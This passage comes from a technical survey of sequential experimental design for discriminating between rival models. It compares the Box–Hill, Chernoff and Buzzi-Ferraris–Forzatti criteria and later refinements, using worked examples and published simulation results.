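With equal probabilities, each symmetric divergence gets a weight of 0.25. The table compares the resulting scores with the exact expected gains, calculated by numerical integration. The last two columns give the chance that a single run leaves the wrong model more probable and the chance that it raises the right model's probability above 0.95, both averaged over the two models.

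| Experiment | Box–Hill score | Exact gain (nats) | Wrong model ahead | Right model above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.34 | 16% | 32% |
| B | 2.0 | 0.50 | 8% | 65% |
| C | 2.3 | 0.28 | 19% | 25% |

The criterion selects C, which is the worst of the three by every other measure in the table. B is the best.

All three scores exceed the ceiling of 0.693 nats, and the linear approximation gives a score of 34 for the surface reaction at 50 kPa. These values are impossible as amounts of information, but a planner could still use them to rank experiments if the bound overstated every gain by a similar factor. With two equally probable models, the factor is never less than two, and it approaches two when the predictive distributions are nearly identical. It is 3 at A, 4 at B and 8 at C, so C ranks first by score but last by information gain.

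Most of C's score comes from results that are almost impossible under model 1. When model 2 is true, its wide distribution often produces measurements far from 10, where model 1's density is tiny. The divergence from model 2 to model 1 is therefore 8.1 nats, compared with 1.0 in the opposite direction. A result of 15 already gives model 2 a probability of 0.9997, which leaves almost no entropy to remove. A result of 20 instead would raise the log odds from 8 to 37, and this increase would still count in full toward the score.

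Model 2's distribution also covers the values that model 1 predicts, so results near 10 do little to distinguish the models. No single result can raise model 1's probability above 0.82, so one run of C can't reach the 0.95 threshold in model 1's favor even if model 1 is true.

Meeter and colleagues note that the bound tends to tighten as one model becomes highly probable. At A, the difference between the score and the gain falls from 0.66 nats when the models are equally probable to 0.02 when one model has probability 0.99. But the gain shrinks too, and the score of 0.040 is still about twice the exact gain of 0.019. The bound is loosest, in nats, early in an investigation, when the models are about equally probable and the prediction variances are largest.

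## What is wrong with the Box–Hill criterion, and how much does it matter?

### Maximizing an upper bound

The Box–Hill score is an upper bound on an experiment's expected information gain, so an experiment can score high and still have a small expected gain. Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximize an upper bound instead of a lower one, since only a high lower bound guarantees a large gain.

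For normal predictive distributions, a lower bound is just as easy to compute. Applying Jensen's inequality in a different place gives

R ≥ −Σᵢ pᵢ ln( Σⱼ pⱼ zᵢⱼ ) − ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(2πe sᵢ)

where zᵢⱼ is the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance sᵢ + sⱼ, evaluated at the gap between the two models' predictions. This bound is crude too. For two identical distributions with equal probabilities, it gives −0.15 nats when the true gain is zero. But for the three experiments in the earlier comparison it gives 0.23 for A, 0.41 for B and −0.03 for C, which ranks them in the same order as the exact gains, whereas the Box–Hill score put C first.

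Meeter and colleagues also warned that a very large divergence can give a high score to an experiment that mainly tests a model the data have almost excluded. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and every prediction has a total variance of 1. The models predict 0, 2 and 0 in experiment X, and 0, 0 and 10 in experiment Y. X separates the two leading models and has an expected gain of about 0.34 nats. Y can only settle whether the third model is right, so its expected gain can't exceed 0.10 nats. The Box–Hill criterion scores Y higher, at 1.96 against 1.00 for X, because the squared gap of 100 outweighs the third model's low probability.

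This distraction is usually brief. If the third model is wrong, a single run of Y reduces its probability to practically zero, and the next experiment compares the two leading models. An investigator can also avoid it by dropping any model whose likelihood falls far enough below the leader's, as Meeter and colleagues did in some of their simulations. The bound also tightens as one model gains probability, but this helps only late in an investigation, after most of the difficult choices.

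### When the probabilities have no effect

With only two models, their probabilities don't affect how the Box–Hill criterion ranks experiments, so it selects the same experiment whether the models are equally probable or one has a probability of 0.99.

The direction of the evidence can matter, though. A run of experiment C produces an average of 1.0 nats of evidence for model 1 if model 1 is true, but 8.1 nats for model 2 if model 2 is true. Experiment B averages 4 nats either way. B is therefore better for confirming model 1 and C for confirming model 2, but the Box–Hill criterion chooses C even when the experimenter is fairly sure of model 1 and wants to confirm it.

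The exact gain does depend on the models' probabilities. When model 1 has probability 0.99, the gains are 0.033 nats for B, 0.025 for C and 0.019 for A. When model 2 has probability 0.99, the gains for A and B stay the same, but the gain for C is at most 0.010, the smallest of the three.

If the two models have equal total variances at every setting, the divergence is the same in both directions, so this objection disappears. A score that depends less on which model currently leads can also be an advantage, because the leader is often wrong early in an investigation.

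### The order of the data

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti showed in 1983 that the same measurements, entered in a different order, can lead to different Box–Hill probabilities. Schwaab and colleagues call this unacceptable and blame the recursive update, which uses the posterior probabilities from one run as the prior probabilities for the next. But a recursive update doesn't depend on the order if its predictive distributions are exact. For two results, a model's joint likelihood can be written either way:

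p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) = p(y₂) p(y₁ | y₂)

The two runs of experiment B described earlier gave 10.6 and then 10.9. The first result multiplied the odds in favor of model 1 by 16.4, and the second multiplied them by 1.7. In the reverse order, 10.9 would have multiplied the odds by 9.0, and 10.6 would then have multiplied them by 3.1. In either order, the two results together multiply the odds by 28.

Sidik derived exact posterior distributions for models that are linear in their constants and have a known noise variance. The precision of the constants (the inverse of their covariance matrix) is the prior precision plus one term for each run, so the order of the runs doesn't affect it.

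The trouble comes from refitting a nonlinear model and treating it as linear around each new fit. For example, a model with one constant θ, currently estimated at 3 with a variance of 1, predicts θ at setting P and θ² at setting Q. The noise variance is 1, and the results are 5 at P and 25 at Q.

- **P first.** The model predicts 3 with a total variance of 2, so the density of the result is 0.104. Refitting moves θ to 4. The model then predicts 16 at Q with a variance of 33, and the density of 25 is 0.0204. The product is 0.0021.
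- **Q first.** The model predicts 9 with a variance of 37, and the density of 25 is only 0.0021. Refitting moves θ to 4.98, so the result at P has a density of 0.397. The product is 0.0008.

Integrating over θ without the linear approximation gives a likelihood of 0.0022. Starting with P gives nearly the same value, but starting with Q understates it by a factor of 2.7. If a rival model had a likelihood of 0.0020 and the same prior probability, this model's posterior probability would be 0.51 starting with P and 0.29 starting with Q.

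An investigator can remove this dependence by recalculating every model's likelihood from all the data after each run. *Discrimination and Criticism of Single-Response Models* (Henson, Box and Stewart, 1996) derives formulas for this calculation, which were used in the comparison of eighteen hydrogenation models.

If a procedure uses preliminary runs only to estimate the constants and then gives the models equal probabilities, it leaves those runs' evidence out of the probabilities. The results can then depend on which runs came first, even when the calculations are exact.

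### How a wrong model can win

Suppose experiment B gave a result of 0, seven standard deviations from model 1's prediction and ten from model 2's. Neither model would be credible, yet model 1's probability would rise above 0.9999999. Schwaab and colleagues credit Atkinson with the objection, made in 1978, that Bayesian procedures force a choice even when every model is bad. The adequacy test in the sequential loop guards against this.

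An adequacy test may not help when a wrong model is almost the same as the right one. Sidik simulated data from the curve 0.5x + 0.1x⁴ for x between −1 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The simpler curve 0.5x + 0.1x² stays within 0.025 of it over that range. After 500 runs chosen with the Box–Hill score, the posterior probabilities still strongly favored the quadratic model, which has fewer constants. The mistake would hardly matter for predictions within the range, but at x = 3 the true curve gives 9.6 and the quadratic gives 2.4.

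Sidik also ran simulations with four nested polynomials, where each simpler model was a special case of the next. The true model's probability rose fairly quickly to between 0.85 and 0.95, then fluctuated without clearly approaching 1. Sidik warned that in such cases a very high stopping threshold could require too many runs, perhaps infinitely many.

### Chernoff's procedure

These objections show that the Box–Hill criterion can choose badly, but they don't show how often it does. Meeter and colleagues compared it in simulations with a procedure that has a proof of optimality. Herman Chernoff had published that procedure in 1959 in *Sequential Design of Experiments*. It treats the hypothesis with the highest likelihood as true and chooses the next experiment as follows:

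1. For every possible experiment and every rival hypothesis, calculate the divergence from the leading hypothesis to the rival, which is the average evidence from one run if the leader is true.
2. Find the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, that produces the most evidence against whichever rival is hardest to reject.
3. After the run, stop if the leader is at least 1/c times as likely as every rival, where c is the cost of one observation relative to the cost of a wrong decision. Otherwise, repeat the process with the current leader.

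Step 2 is a game against an imaginary opponent who always picks the rival model that is hardest to rule out. Bataille (1973), in *Plans d'expériences séquentielles et discrimination entre modèles*, uses an example to show why the solution may be random. A doctor wants to know whether a drug raises blood glucose by a fixed amount or in proportion to the dose. Repeating one dose could not distinguish the two models, since a fixed effect of the right size would produce the same rise. When the proportional model is ahead, Chernoff's procedure chooses at random, with equal probability, between no drug and the maximum dose. This spreads the doses as widely as possible and so maximizes the fixed-effect model's misfit.

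When the cost per observation, c, is very small, the expected number of observations is approximately −ln(c)/I, where I is the evidence per observation that the procedure guarantees against the rival hardest to rule out. Chernoff proved that in this limit, any procedure with a substantially lower expected cost under one hypothesis must have a cost of a larger order of magnitude under another. The proof doesn't cover investigations that stop early because observations are expensive. Chernoff also recognized that the procedure could choose its first experiments badly, because an experiment that is efficient when the leading hypothesis is right may be inefficient when it is wrong.

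### Finding the odd coin

In the first set of simulations, one of k coins had a different chance of landing heads from the rest, and the procedures had to find this odd coin, knowing both chances. Tossing the suspected coin produces evidence against every rival hypothesis at once, while tossing another coin tests only the hypothesis that the coin tossed is the odd one, but may test it more strongly.

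With three or more coins, the Box–Hill criterion always selects the coin most likely to be the odd one. Chernoff's procedure does the same, unless tossing one of the other coins at random would produce more evidence against the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out.

Meeter and colleagues ran one three-coin setting in which the two procedures disagreed. Box–Hill's predicted efficiency relative to Chernoff's procedure was 0.80, and Box–Hill's shortest run was 95 tosses. Both figures would result if ordinary coins landed heads 5% of the time and the odd coin 0.25%. With those values, each toss of the suspected coin produces on average 0.041 nats of evidence against each rival. Chernoff's procedure chooses at random between the other two coins, which produces on average 0.052 nats per toss, so it should need fewer tosses. The approximation predicts 89 for Chernoff and 112 for Box–Hill.

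The simulations, with 100 runs for each procedure and a stopping ratio of 99 to 1, gave a different order:

| Procedure | Mean number of tosses | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | 201 | 28–614 |
| Box–Hill | 140 | 95–322 |
| Modified Chernoff | 115 | 18–386 |

Chernoff's procedure can keep tossing a coin after the data have almost ruled it out, because it chooses between the two rivals at random. The modified version tosses the coin with the second-highest likelihood, so it concentrates on the rival that still needs to be rejected. In the long run, the modified version should toss the two rivals equally often and perform as well as the original, but here it needed 43% fewer tosses.

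With two coins, the Box–Hill scores are always tied, so Meeter and colleagues had the procedure choose a coin at random. It still needed only slightly more tosses than Chernoff's procedure, averaging 14.5 against 13.8 in one setting and 35.6 against 34.7 in another.

Choosing coins at random increased the number of tosses far more. Meeter and colleagues compared random choice with the Box–Hill and Chernoff procedures, which made identical choices when the odd coin landed heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. With three coins, the two procedures averaged 1,518 tosses, against 2,695 for random choice. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206.

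### Three normal populations

The second problem involved three normal populations with known means and a common known variance. The investigator didn't know which population had which mean, so there were six hypotheses, one for each possible arrangement. In each experiment, the investigator chose a population and drew one observation from it.

When the means are equally spaced, Chernoff's procedure draws seven times out of nine from the population that appears to have the middle mean, and one time in nine from each of the others. Meeter and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each procedure at three levels of difficulty. On average, Chernoff's procedure used 65 observations and Box–Hill used 64 at the easiest level, 266 and 230 at the middle level, and 1,084 and 918 at the hardest. The last two differences are roughly four times their standard errors.

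When the means are unequally spaced, several mixtures of experiments can be equally good against the hardest rival, and Chernoff's theory doesn't determine which to use. Meeter and colleagues tried two of them for means whose larger gap was √2 times the smaller. The first mixture drew equally from the two populations with the closest means. The second drew from the same two in proportions that also balanced the evidence against the remaining rivals. At the middle level of difficulty, the first mixture needed an average of 229 observations, the second 190 and Box–Hill 191. At the hardest level, the first needed 853, the second 794 and Box–Hill 746.

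As Meeter and colleagues point out, Chernoff's proof of optimal performance depends on c becoming very small. They kept c at 1/99 throughout these simulations, so the proof doesn't guarantee optimal performance here, even with a thousand observations.

### An exponential curve against polynomials

The third problem was the exponential curve described earlier, which is closer to a chemical investigation because the models' constants are unknown. The noise variance was 1, the rivals included polynomials of up to second degree, and there were 17 settings to choose from. Chernoff's procedure required solving a linear program after every run to find the best mixture.

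The table compares the Box–Hill errors after twenty preliminary runs, given earlier, with those of Chernoff's procedure, again in 100 simulations each. It also gives the mean number of additional runs in the simulations where the true model was accepted.

| Stopping ratio | Weak models dropped early? | Errors, Chernoff | Errors, Box–Hill | Additional runs, Chernoff | Additional runs, Box–Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
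| 99 to 1 | Yes | 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 99 to 1 | No | 7 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 9,999 to 1 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 9,999 to 1 | No | 8 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Box–Hill made fewer errors in all four comparisons, 10 in total against 23, although none of the individual differences is conclusive with only 100 simulations. At the stricter threshold, it also needed about a quarter fewer additional runs. Its advantage was clearer with only five preliminary runs. In that case it needed 16% to 30% fewer additional runs, depending on the threshold and whether weak models were dropped, and Meeter and colleagues report that it also made fewer errors.

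### Why a rule without an optimality proof did well

Meeter and colleagues suggest that Box–Hill succeeded because it didn't settle on a single strategy until the data clearly favored one hypothesis. Chernoff's procedure settles on a strategy after the first observation. Yet the abstract of Chernoff's 1959 paper describes a scientist whose first experiments are "preliminary and tentative" and who designs more informative ones as the theory becomes clearer.

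In the simulations with coins that landed heads 45% and 50% of the time, the approximation −ln(c)/I gives 918 tosses however many coins there are, which is roughly the number needed to confirm a leader that is already correct. The actual average rose from 1,518 tosses with three coins to 6,060 with twelve, because the procedure spent more tosses finding the odd coin. Chernoff's proof leaves out this search because confirmation would take far longer than the search if the investigator demanded extremely strong evidence, but at a ratio of 99 to 1 the search can take most of the tosses.

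The Box–Hill score is better suited to the search because it averages over the possibility that each model is true, including models that are currently behind. It can therefore be used to choose a useful experiment even when the wrong model is ahead.

These results don't show that Box–Hill is close to the best possible procedure. The modified Chernoff procedure beat it in the three-coin problem. Meeter and colleagues expected progress to come from procedures that first look for the most promising hypotheses and then switch to a version of Chernoff's strategy. Bataille was more critical, writing that attempts to improve on Chernoff's procedure by choosing better early experiments, including Box and Hill's, had not succeeded, but reported no simulations to support this.

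Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, was cautious about methods that plan only one experiment ahead, as Box–Hill does. He wrote that they often seem satisfactory, but that investigators seldom compare them with optimal procedures. In his example from numerical optimization, taking the best single step each time can approach a maximum slowly, although two steps chosen together would reach it exactly.

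Sidik's simulations show that Box–Hill can also go wrong early. The proportion of correct choices fell fairly quickly as the initial estimates of the true model's constants got further from the actual values. Sidik had given the rival models the best estimates they could have, so this was an unusually severe test. One remedy he suggested was to require a minimum number of runs before stopping, however high a model's probability had risen.

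## How does the Buzzi-Ferraris–Forzatti procedure differ?

In 1983, Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti replaced both the design criterion and the decision rule of the Box–Hill procedure. Their design criterion compares the gap between the models' predicted means with the uncertainty of that gap. A difference in spread alone does not raise an experiment's score, whereas under the Box–Hill criterion it led to the choice of experiment C. Their decision rule tests each model against the data separately instead of dividing probability among the models, so the order of the data no longer matters.

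### The 1983 criterion

For M models, the criterion is the variance of the predicted means around their average, divided by the models' average total variance (noise plus prediction variance). Schwaab and colleagues write it as

D(x) = Σ (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² / { (M − 1) [ Mσ² + Σ vᵢ ] }

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs i < j, σ² is the noise variance and vᵢ is the prediction variance of model i. They compare the ratio to the classical F statistic, which tests whether one variance is larger than another by more than chance would explain. For two models it reduces to

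D(x) = (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)² / (2σ² + v₁ + v₂)

The table applies this to the three experiments from the earlier sections, where σ² is 1.

| Experiment | Squared gap | 2σ² + v₁ + v₂ | Score | Box–Hill score | Exact gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 18 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 26.25 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.28 |

The criterion selects B and puts the three experiments in the same order as the exact gain, though this agreement doesn't always hold. When two equally probable models have the same total variance s, the new score is d²/2s, where d is the gap, and the Box–Hill score is proportional to d²/s. The exact gain also rises with d²/s, so all three measures must rank A and B the same way. The measures can disagree when an experiment gives the two models different total variances, as C does.

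In a fourth experiment, both prediction variances are negligible and the predictions differ by 1. Its score is 0.5, about fifty times that of C, but its exact gain is 0.11 nats, less than half of C's. If the choice were only between this experiment and C, the criterion would select the less informative one.

There is still a case for ignoring differences in spread. Most of the information in C comes from model 2's prediction variance of 24, and the linear approximation used to calculate such variances can be badly wrong far from the data. A gap between predicted means also depends on the fitted constants, but a planner who counts spread as evidence relies on the variance estimates alone.

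Olofsson and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic. That description fits the denominator, which counts the noise twice, once for each model's predicted result, although the investigator will make only one measurement. The denominator also adds the two prediction variances as if the errors were independent. Both models are fitted to the same data, so their errors are often positively correlated. When they are, the difference between the predictions is less uncertain than the formula implies. Donckels and colleagues concede that a similar assumption in their version isn't entirely valid, but consider it reasonable in a heuristic.

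### Several responses

In 1984 Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti, with Emig and Hofmann, extended the two-model form to experiments that measure several responses:

D(x) = (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)ᵀ W⁻¹ (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), with W = 2V + V₁ + V₂

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are lists of predicted responses, V is the covariance matrix of the noise, and V₁ and V₂ are the covariance matrices of the two models' predictions. Like the multi-response Box–Hill criterion, this form accounts for correlations. In the earlier example of two responses with a correlation of 0.9, the score is 0.53 if model 2 predicts 1 more than model 1 for both responses, but 10 if it predicts 1 more for one and 1 less for the other.

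A version published in 1990 adds a term for the noise:

D(x) = (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)ᵀ W⁻¹ (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) + tr(2V W⁻¹)

The sum is the average value the 1984 score would take if independent measurement noise were added to each model's predictions. For a single response, the extra term is 2σ²/(2σ² + v₁ + v₂). This is close to 1 where the models' predictions are precise and close to 0 where they are very uncertain, so the 1990 version tends to favor settings near the existing data. It gives 2.1 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.09 for C, so the ranking is unchanged.

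### The threshold

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti also used the score to decide whether another experiment was worth running. With one response, the investigator should stop if even the best available setting scores below 1. With several responses, the threshold is the number of responses.

A score below 1 means the squared gap between the predictions is smaller than the variance the formula assigns to it. The next run would then probably not rule out either model. A wider range of settings or a more precise instrument might still distinguish them, so a low score doesn't show that the models are equivalent or that either is right.

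A score just above 1 isn't very encouraging either. Schwaab and colleagues explain the threshold by noting that the scores should follow a chi-squared distribution when the models perform similarly. The mean of that distribution is the number of responses, so a score at the threshold is what chance would produce on average. With one response, chance alone would produce a score above 1 about 32% of the time.

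The threshold suits the 1983 and 1984 forms, but Schwaab and colleagues report that Buzzi-Ferraris and coworkers also applied it to the 1990 form, where it tests a different condition. With one response, the 1990 score exceeds 1 whenever the squared gap is larger than v₁ + v₂, however noisy the measurement. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the gap is 0.1 and each prediction variance is 0.001. The 1983 form gives 0.005, so the investigator stops, but the 1990 form gives 1.004, so the investigator continues even though the gap in the next experiment is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

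The rule can also stop an investigation too early. In a simulation with five rate laws for the water–gas shift reaction, Schwaab and colleagues found that the third and fourth designed runs scored only 0.53 and 0.60, below the threshold, but they ran them anyway. Later runs scored as high as 10, and after nine designed runs they had identified the law that generated the data. The threshold is applied to one run at a time using the current prediction variances, so it doesn't account for how each run reduces those variances or for the combined evidence from several weak results.

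### Discarding models one at a time

The investigator uses the score only to choose each experiment. After each run, the investigator judges the models with an adequacy test, usually the chi-squared test described earlier. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of measurements minus the number of fitted constants.

The investigator tests each model separately, so all of them may fail, which Box–Hill probabilities can't show. Several models may also remain when no available experiment scores above the threshold.

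One of Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's own examples compared five rate laws for making methanol from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. According to Schwaab and colleagues, three designed experiments were enough to discard one law and conclude that the other four could not be separated. Schwaab and colleagues simulated the problem again with new data and also had to stop after three designed experiments. At that point, the law that had generated the data had a 26.4% share of Schwaab and colleagues' fit-based probability, slightly less than a wrong law's 27.8%. They recommend that investigators in this position review the experimental setup and the range of settings.

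Testing each model separately can fail to reject a wrong model, because it ignores how well the rivals fit the same data. Suppose model 1 is right, both models fit the earlier runs equally well, and experiment B adds 8 to model 2's sum of squares beyond what noise contributes. If the data leave 10 degrees of freedom, a test at the 95% level rejects model 2 about 44% of the time. With many earlier runs and 40 degrees of freedom, the figure is only 22%, since the scatter in those runs makes the misfit harder to detect. A direct comparison of the two models suffers much less, because that scatter affects both and largely cancels. In such a comparison, a result of 10 at B would raise model 1's posterior probability from 0.50 to 0.98.

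Small samples cause a different difficulty because they contain too few runs for the misfit to build up. The wrong law for the surface reaction could therefore often pass when the investigator had made only one run at each low pressure.

The chi-squared test also requires a known noise variance. With eight runs at each low pressure and one at 50 kPa, the Langmuir–Hinshelwood sum of squares averages 62 if Eley–Rideal is true, above the limit of 35. An investigator who assumed a noise variance of 0.2 when the true value was 0.1 would calculate half that sum, 31, and keep the wrong law. One who assumed 0.05 would double every sum and usually reject the right law as well.

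If repeated runs are available, an F test can use their scatter in place of a known noise variance. It divides the variance of a model's misfit by the variance among the repeats. The 24 low-pressure runs give the noise estimate 21 degrees of freedom, which puts the 95% limit at 3.5. The ratio for Langmuir–Hinshelwood would average about 20, far above that limit. If the noise estimate came from only three repeats at one setting, the limit would be 19.

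Even with the correct noise variance, a 95% test rejects a true model 5% of the time, and testing after every run gives that model several chances to be rejected. In 2012, Donckels and colleagues simulated 600 investigations of nine glucokinase models, using four design criteria and a chi-squared test. In 18 of the investigations, the test rejected every model, including the one that had generated the data.

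A rejected model may pass a later adequacy test. In one scenario studied by Donckels and colleagues, the median number of adequate models rose from five to nine after the first experiment designed with the Buzzi-Ferraris criterion. They therefore recommend retesting all the models, including those already discarded, whenever new data arrive.

### Scoring by the number of models eliminated

A planner can build the adequacy test into the design criterion. In *Design of experiments for discrimination of rival models*, Alberton, Schwaab and colleagues (2012) score an experiment by the number of models it is expected to eliminate. They assume one model is true, use it to predict the results, refit the rivals to those results, and count how many fail the adequacy test. They repeat the calculation with each of the other models assumed true.

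Unlike the squared gap, this count depends on which model is true. In the surface reaction, suppose the investigator has made one run at each of the three low pressures and is considering a run at 50 kPa. If Langmuir–Hinshelwood is true, the refitted Eley–Rideal law has a sum of squares of about 80, above the limit of 6 for two degrees of freedom, so the run eliminates Eley–Rideal. If Eley–Rideal is true, the refitted Langmuir–Hinshelwood law has a sum of about 5, which is within the limit, so the run eliminates neither model.

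The investigator still has to combine these counts into one score. Alberton and colleagues list three ways: maximize the worst case, weight the counts by the models' probabilities, or weight them equally. The run at 50 kPa scores 0 by the worst case and 0.5 with equal weights. The result is easy to interpret, but for every candidate experiment the investigator has to refit each rival under each assumption about which model is true.

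### Pairs, groups and weights

With more than two models, the 1983 formula pools them all into one score, so one poorly determined model can make the score low even when the experiment would separate two others well. Suppose three models predict 0, 4 and 2, with total variances of 1, 1 and 40. The pooled score is 24/84, or 0.29, which is below the threshold. The score for the first two models alone is 16/2, or 8. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti recognized that scoring models in pairs might be better, and the later refinements do so.

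Pooling can also favor experiments that sort the models into groups. Suppose four equally probable models each have a total variance of 1. They predict 0, 0, 6 and 6 in one experiment, and 0, 2, 4 and 6 in another. The first experiment has the higher pooled score, 12 against 6.7. But it can't separate the models within each group, so its expected information gain can't exceed 0.69 nats, while the second's is 0.85. Scoring by the most widely separated pair gives a tie, because each experiment has two models whose predictions are 6 apart.

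Olofsson and colleagues attribute this objection to Michalik and coworkers, who raised it in 2010 against both the Box–Hill and the Buzzi-Ferraris criteria. They also report that Buzzi-Ferraris replied the same year that a decisive result between two groups may be more useful in practice than a partial result among many models.

Pairwise scoring has its own weakness, since the pair with the highest score may consist of two models that already fit badly. In the repeated methanol simulation, the first designed experiment compared laws with shares of 10.2% and 6.9%, although the other three had 27% or 28% each. Schwaab and colleagues therefore multiply each pair's score by a weight:

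D(x) = (Pᵢ Pⱼ)ᶻ (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² / (2σ² + vᵢ + vⱼ)

Pᵢ is the probability that a correct model would have a sum of squares at least as large as model i's, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all the models. Because the calculation uses all the data at once, Pᵢ doesn't depend on the order of the data.

The investigator chooses the exponent z. Setting z to 0 removes the weights. With z at 1, the first methanol experiment compares one of the stronger laws with a weak one, rather than comparing two weak ones. Higher values put more weight on the leading models, which Schwaab and colleagues describe as accepting more risk to finish sooner. Like the Box–Hill weights, these weights don't affect the choice of experiment when there are only two models.

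### Counting what the next run will teach

All these versions use the prediction variances from before the new run, although refitting will reduce them. Two groups independently proposed using the variances expected after the run: Schwaab and colleagues in 2008 and Donckels and colleagues in 2009, who call their version anticipatory. The calculation is cheap. It adds the information that the proposed experiment should provide about the constants to the information already available, and the result doesn't depend on what the experiment measures. For one new measurement, a prediction variance v at that setting falls to

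v′ = vσ² / (v + σ²)

The change can reverse the choice of experiment. Schwaab and colleagues compared the Langmuir and Freundlich laws, which describe how much gas a solid adsorbs at a given pressure, after three simulated measurements between 0.5 and 2 bar. The original criterion selected the lowest pressure allowed, 0.05 bar, with a score of 4.4, while the anticipatory version selected the highest, 5 bar, with a score of 10.05. Both runs identified the right law, with shares of 98.2% and 99.2% respectively. The run at 5 bar also determined the constants more precisely, with a standard error of 0.13 for the solid's estimated capacity, compared with 0.27 at 0.05 bar.

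In their enzyme study, Donckels and colleagues applied the anticipatory version to the two glucokinase mechanisms that had fitted 80 simulated measurements almost equally well. The new experiment would last 20 minutes and measure glucose and ADP, so they had only to choose the ten sampling times. The mechanisms' predictions differed most around 12 minutes, with smaller differences near 7 and 17 minutes.

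Hunter and Reiner's rule placed most of the samples near 12 minutes. Dividing by the noise variance moved some of them to 7 and 17 minutes, where the measurements were more precise. The original Buzzi-Ferraris criterion gave its best set of sampling times a total score of only 1.14, because the models' predictions were very uncertain wherever they differed. Chen and Asprey had proposed a threshold for such experiments equal to the number of samples times the number of responses. Here it was 20, so an investigator who followed it would not have run the experiment.

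The anticipatory version spread the ten samples over all three periods. When Donckels and colleagues limited it to one or two samples, it placed none in the period around 12 minutes, because so few measurements could not reduce the uncertainty there enough. With three or more, it included that period. After they simulated the experiment and refitted the models, the prediction uncertainties were closer to those used in the anticipatory version than to those used in the original criterion.

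With ten samples, its choice resembled that of Hunter and Reiner's rule with noise weighting, probably because v′ can't exceed σ², however large v is. For a single measurement, the denominator therefore always lies between 2σ² and 4σ². The anticipatory score stays within a factor of two of the squared gap divided by 2σ², so large prediction variances can lower it by at most half.

At experiment A, each prediction variance falls from 8 to 0.89, and the score rises from 2.0 to 9.5. B's score rises only from 4.0 to 5.3, and C's reaches 0.08. The anticipatory version therefore selects A, as Hunter and Reiner's rule does, although B has the larger exact gain. It accounts for the drop in variance after refitting, but not for the narrowing of the gap, which removed A's advantage in the earlier comparison.

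Schwaab and colleagues defend their version with an example that has the same flaw. They compare a straight line through the origin with a line that has an intercept. As the new setting moves farther out, the original score levels off, which they consider strange, while the anticipatory score grows without limit. But the evidence from a single run levels off too. If the true line has an intercept, the line through the origin can still pass close to the new run, however far out it is, by changing its slope, and it then misses each earlier point by no more than about the intercept.

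Extrapolation can also produce absurdly high scores. In the simulation with five water–gas shift laws, the first run the anticipatory version selected had a score of 2.6 × 10⁸. With a noise variance of 10⁻⁶, the two fitted laws must have predicted rates at least 23 units apart, but the measured rate was 0.0096. The sequence still identified the right law after nine designed runs, the same number as the original criterion needed.

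An optimistic score may do less harm than one that steers the investigator away from informative settings. Donckels and colleagues point out that predictions are most uncertain where they are most sensitive to the constants, and measurements there give the most information about those constants. The original criterion tends not to select such settings, and in their 600 simulations it was slower than the anticipatory version, though it never ended with the wrong model.

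## Do later criteria do better in simulation?

Statisticians and engineers have proposed several criteria since 1975, each meant to fix a particular fault in earlier ones. Olofsson and colleagues tested some of them against the Box–Hill and Buzzi-Ferraris criteria on simulated problems. With the same decision rule, the newer criteria usually led to the right model about as often as the older ones, while changing the decision rule made a much larger difference.

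### Borth's total entropy

The Box–Hill criterion gives no credit for learning the models' constants. In 1975, Borth proposed scoring an experiment by the expected fall in total entropy, which covers uncertainty about the constants as well as about the model. Ng and Chick, in *Design of Follow-Up Experiments for Improving Model Discrimination and Parameter Estimation*, describe how it splits into two terms:

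score = R + Σ pᵢ Iᵢ

R is the exact expected information gain about the models, and Iᵢ is the expected gain about the constants of model i if that model is true. For one measurement, the usual linear approximation gives Iᵢ = ½ ln(sᵢ/σ²), where sᵢ is the model's total variance and σ² is the noise variance. A measurement therefore gives the most information about the constants where the model's prediction is most uncertain.

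The constants contribute 1.10 nats at experiment A, 0.35 at B and 0.86 at C. Adding the exact gains of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.28 gives totals of 1.44, 0.85 and 1.14. Borth's criterion therefore selects A and ranks B last, although B is the best of the three for telling the models apart.

An investigator who needs good estimates of the constants might accept that choice, but the balance between the two aims is arbitrary, because R has an upper limit and the gain about the constants does not. Ng and Chick therefore rescale each term to run from 0 to 1 over the available designs and let the investigator choose the weights. They also replace R with the Box–Hill score, because Borth's criterion requires slow numerical integration. In one of their examples, evaluating every possible set of four extra runs took 453 hours with Borth's criterion and less than two hours with theirs. A drawback of the replacement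 is that, with equal weights, their version selects C, the experiment that the Box–Hill score overrates.

They tried the criteria on a published set of 32 runs of a chemical reactor. Starting from the same 12 runs each time, they used each criterion to choose three more from the remaining 20, to help decide which of 32,768 possible regression models was best. The same model had the highest posterior probability each time. The value was 0.189 with their criterion, 0.156 with the Box–Hill score alone and 0.132 with Borth's, but one data set is not enough to rank the criteria.

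*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) still uses Borth's idea. It chooses experiments by the joint information gain about the model and its constants, which is Borth's sum without Ng and Chick's rescaling.

### Four models in two pairs

Michalik and coworkers wanted a criterion that avoids *lumping*, where several models make nearly the same prediction, so an experiment can separate only groups of models. In the earlier example, four equally probable models predict 0, 0, 6 and 6 in one experiment (the paired experiment) and 0, 2, 4 and 6 in another (the spread experiment). The paired experiment scores higher on the Box–Hill criterion, as it did on the pooled Buzzi-Ferraris score.

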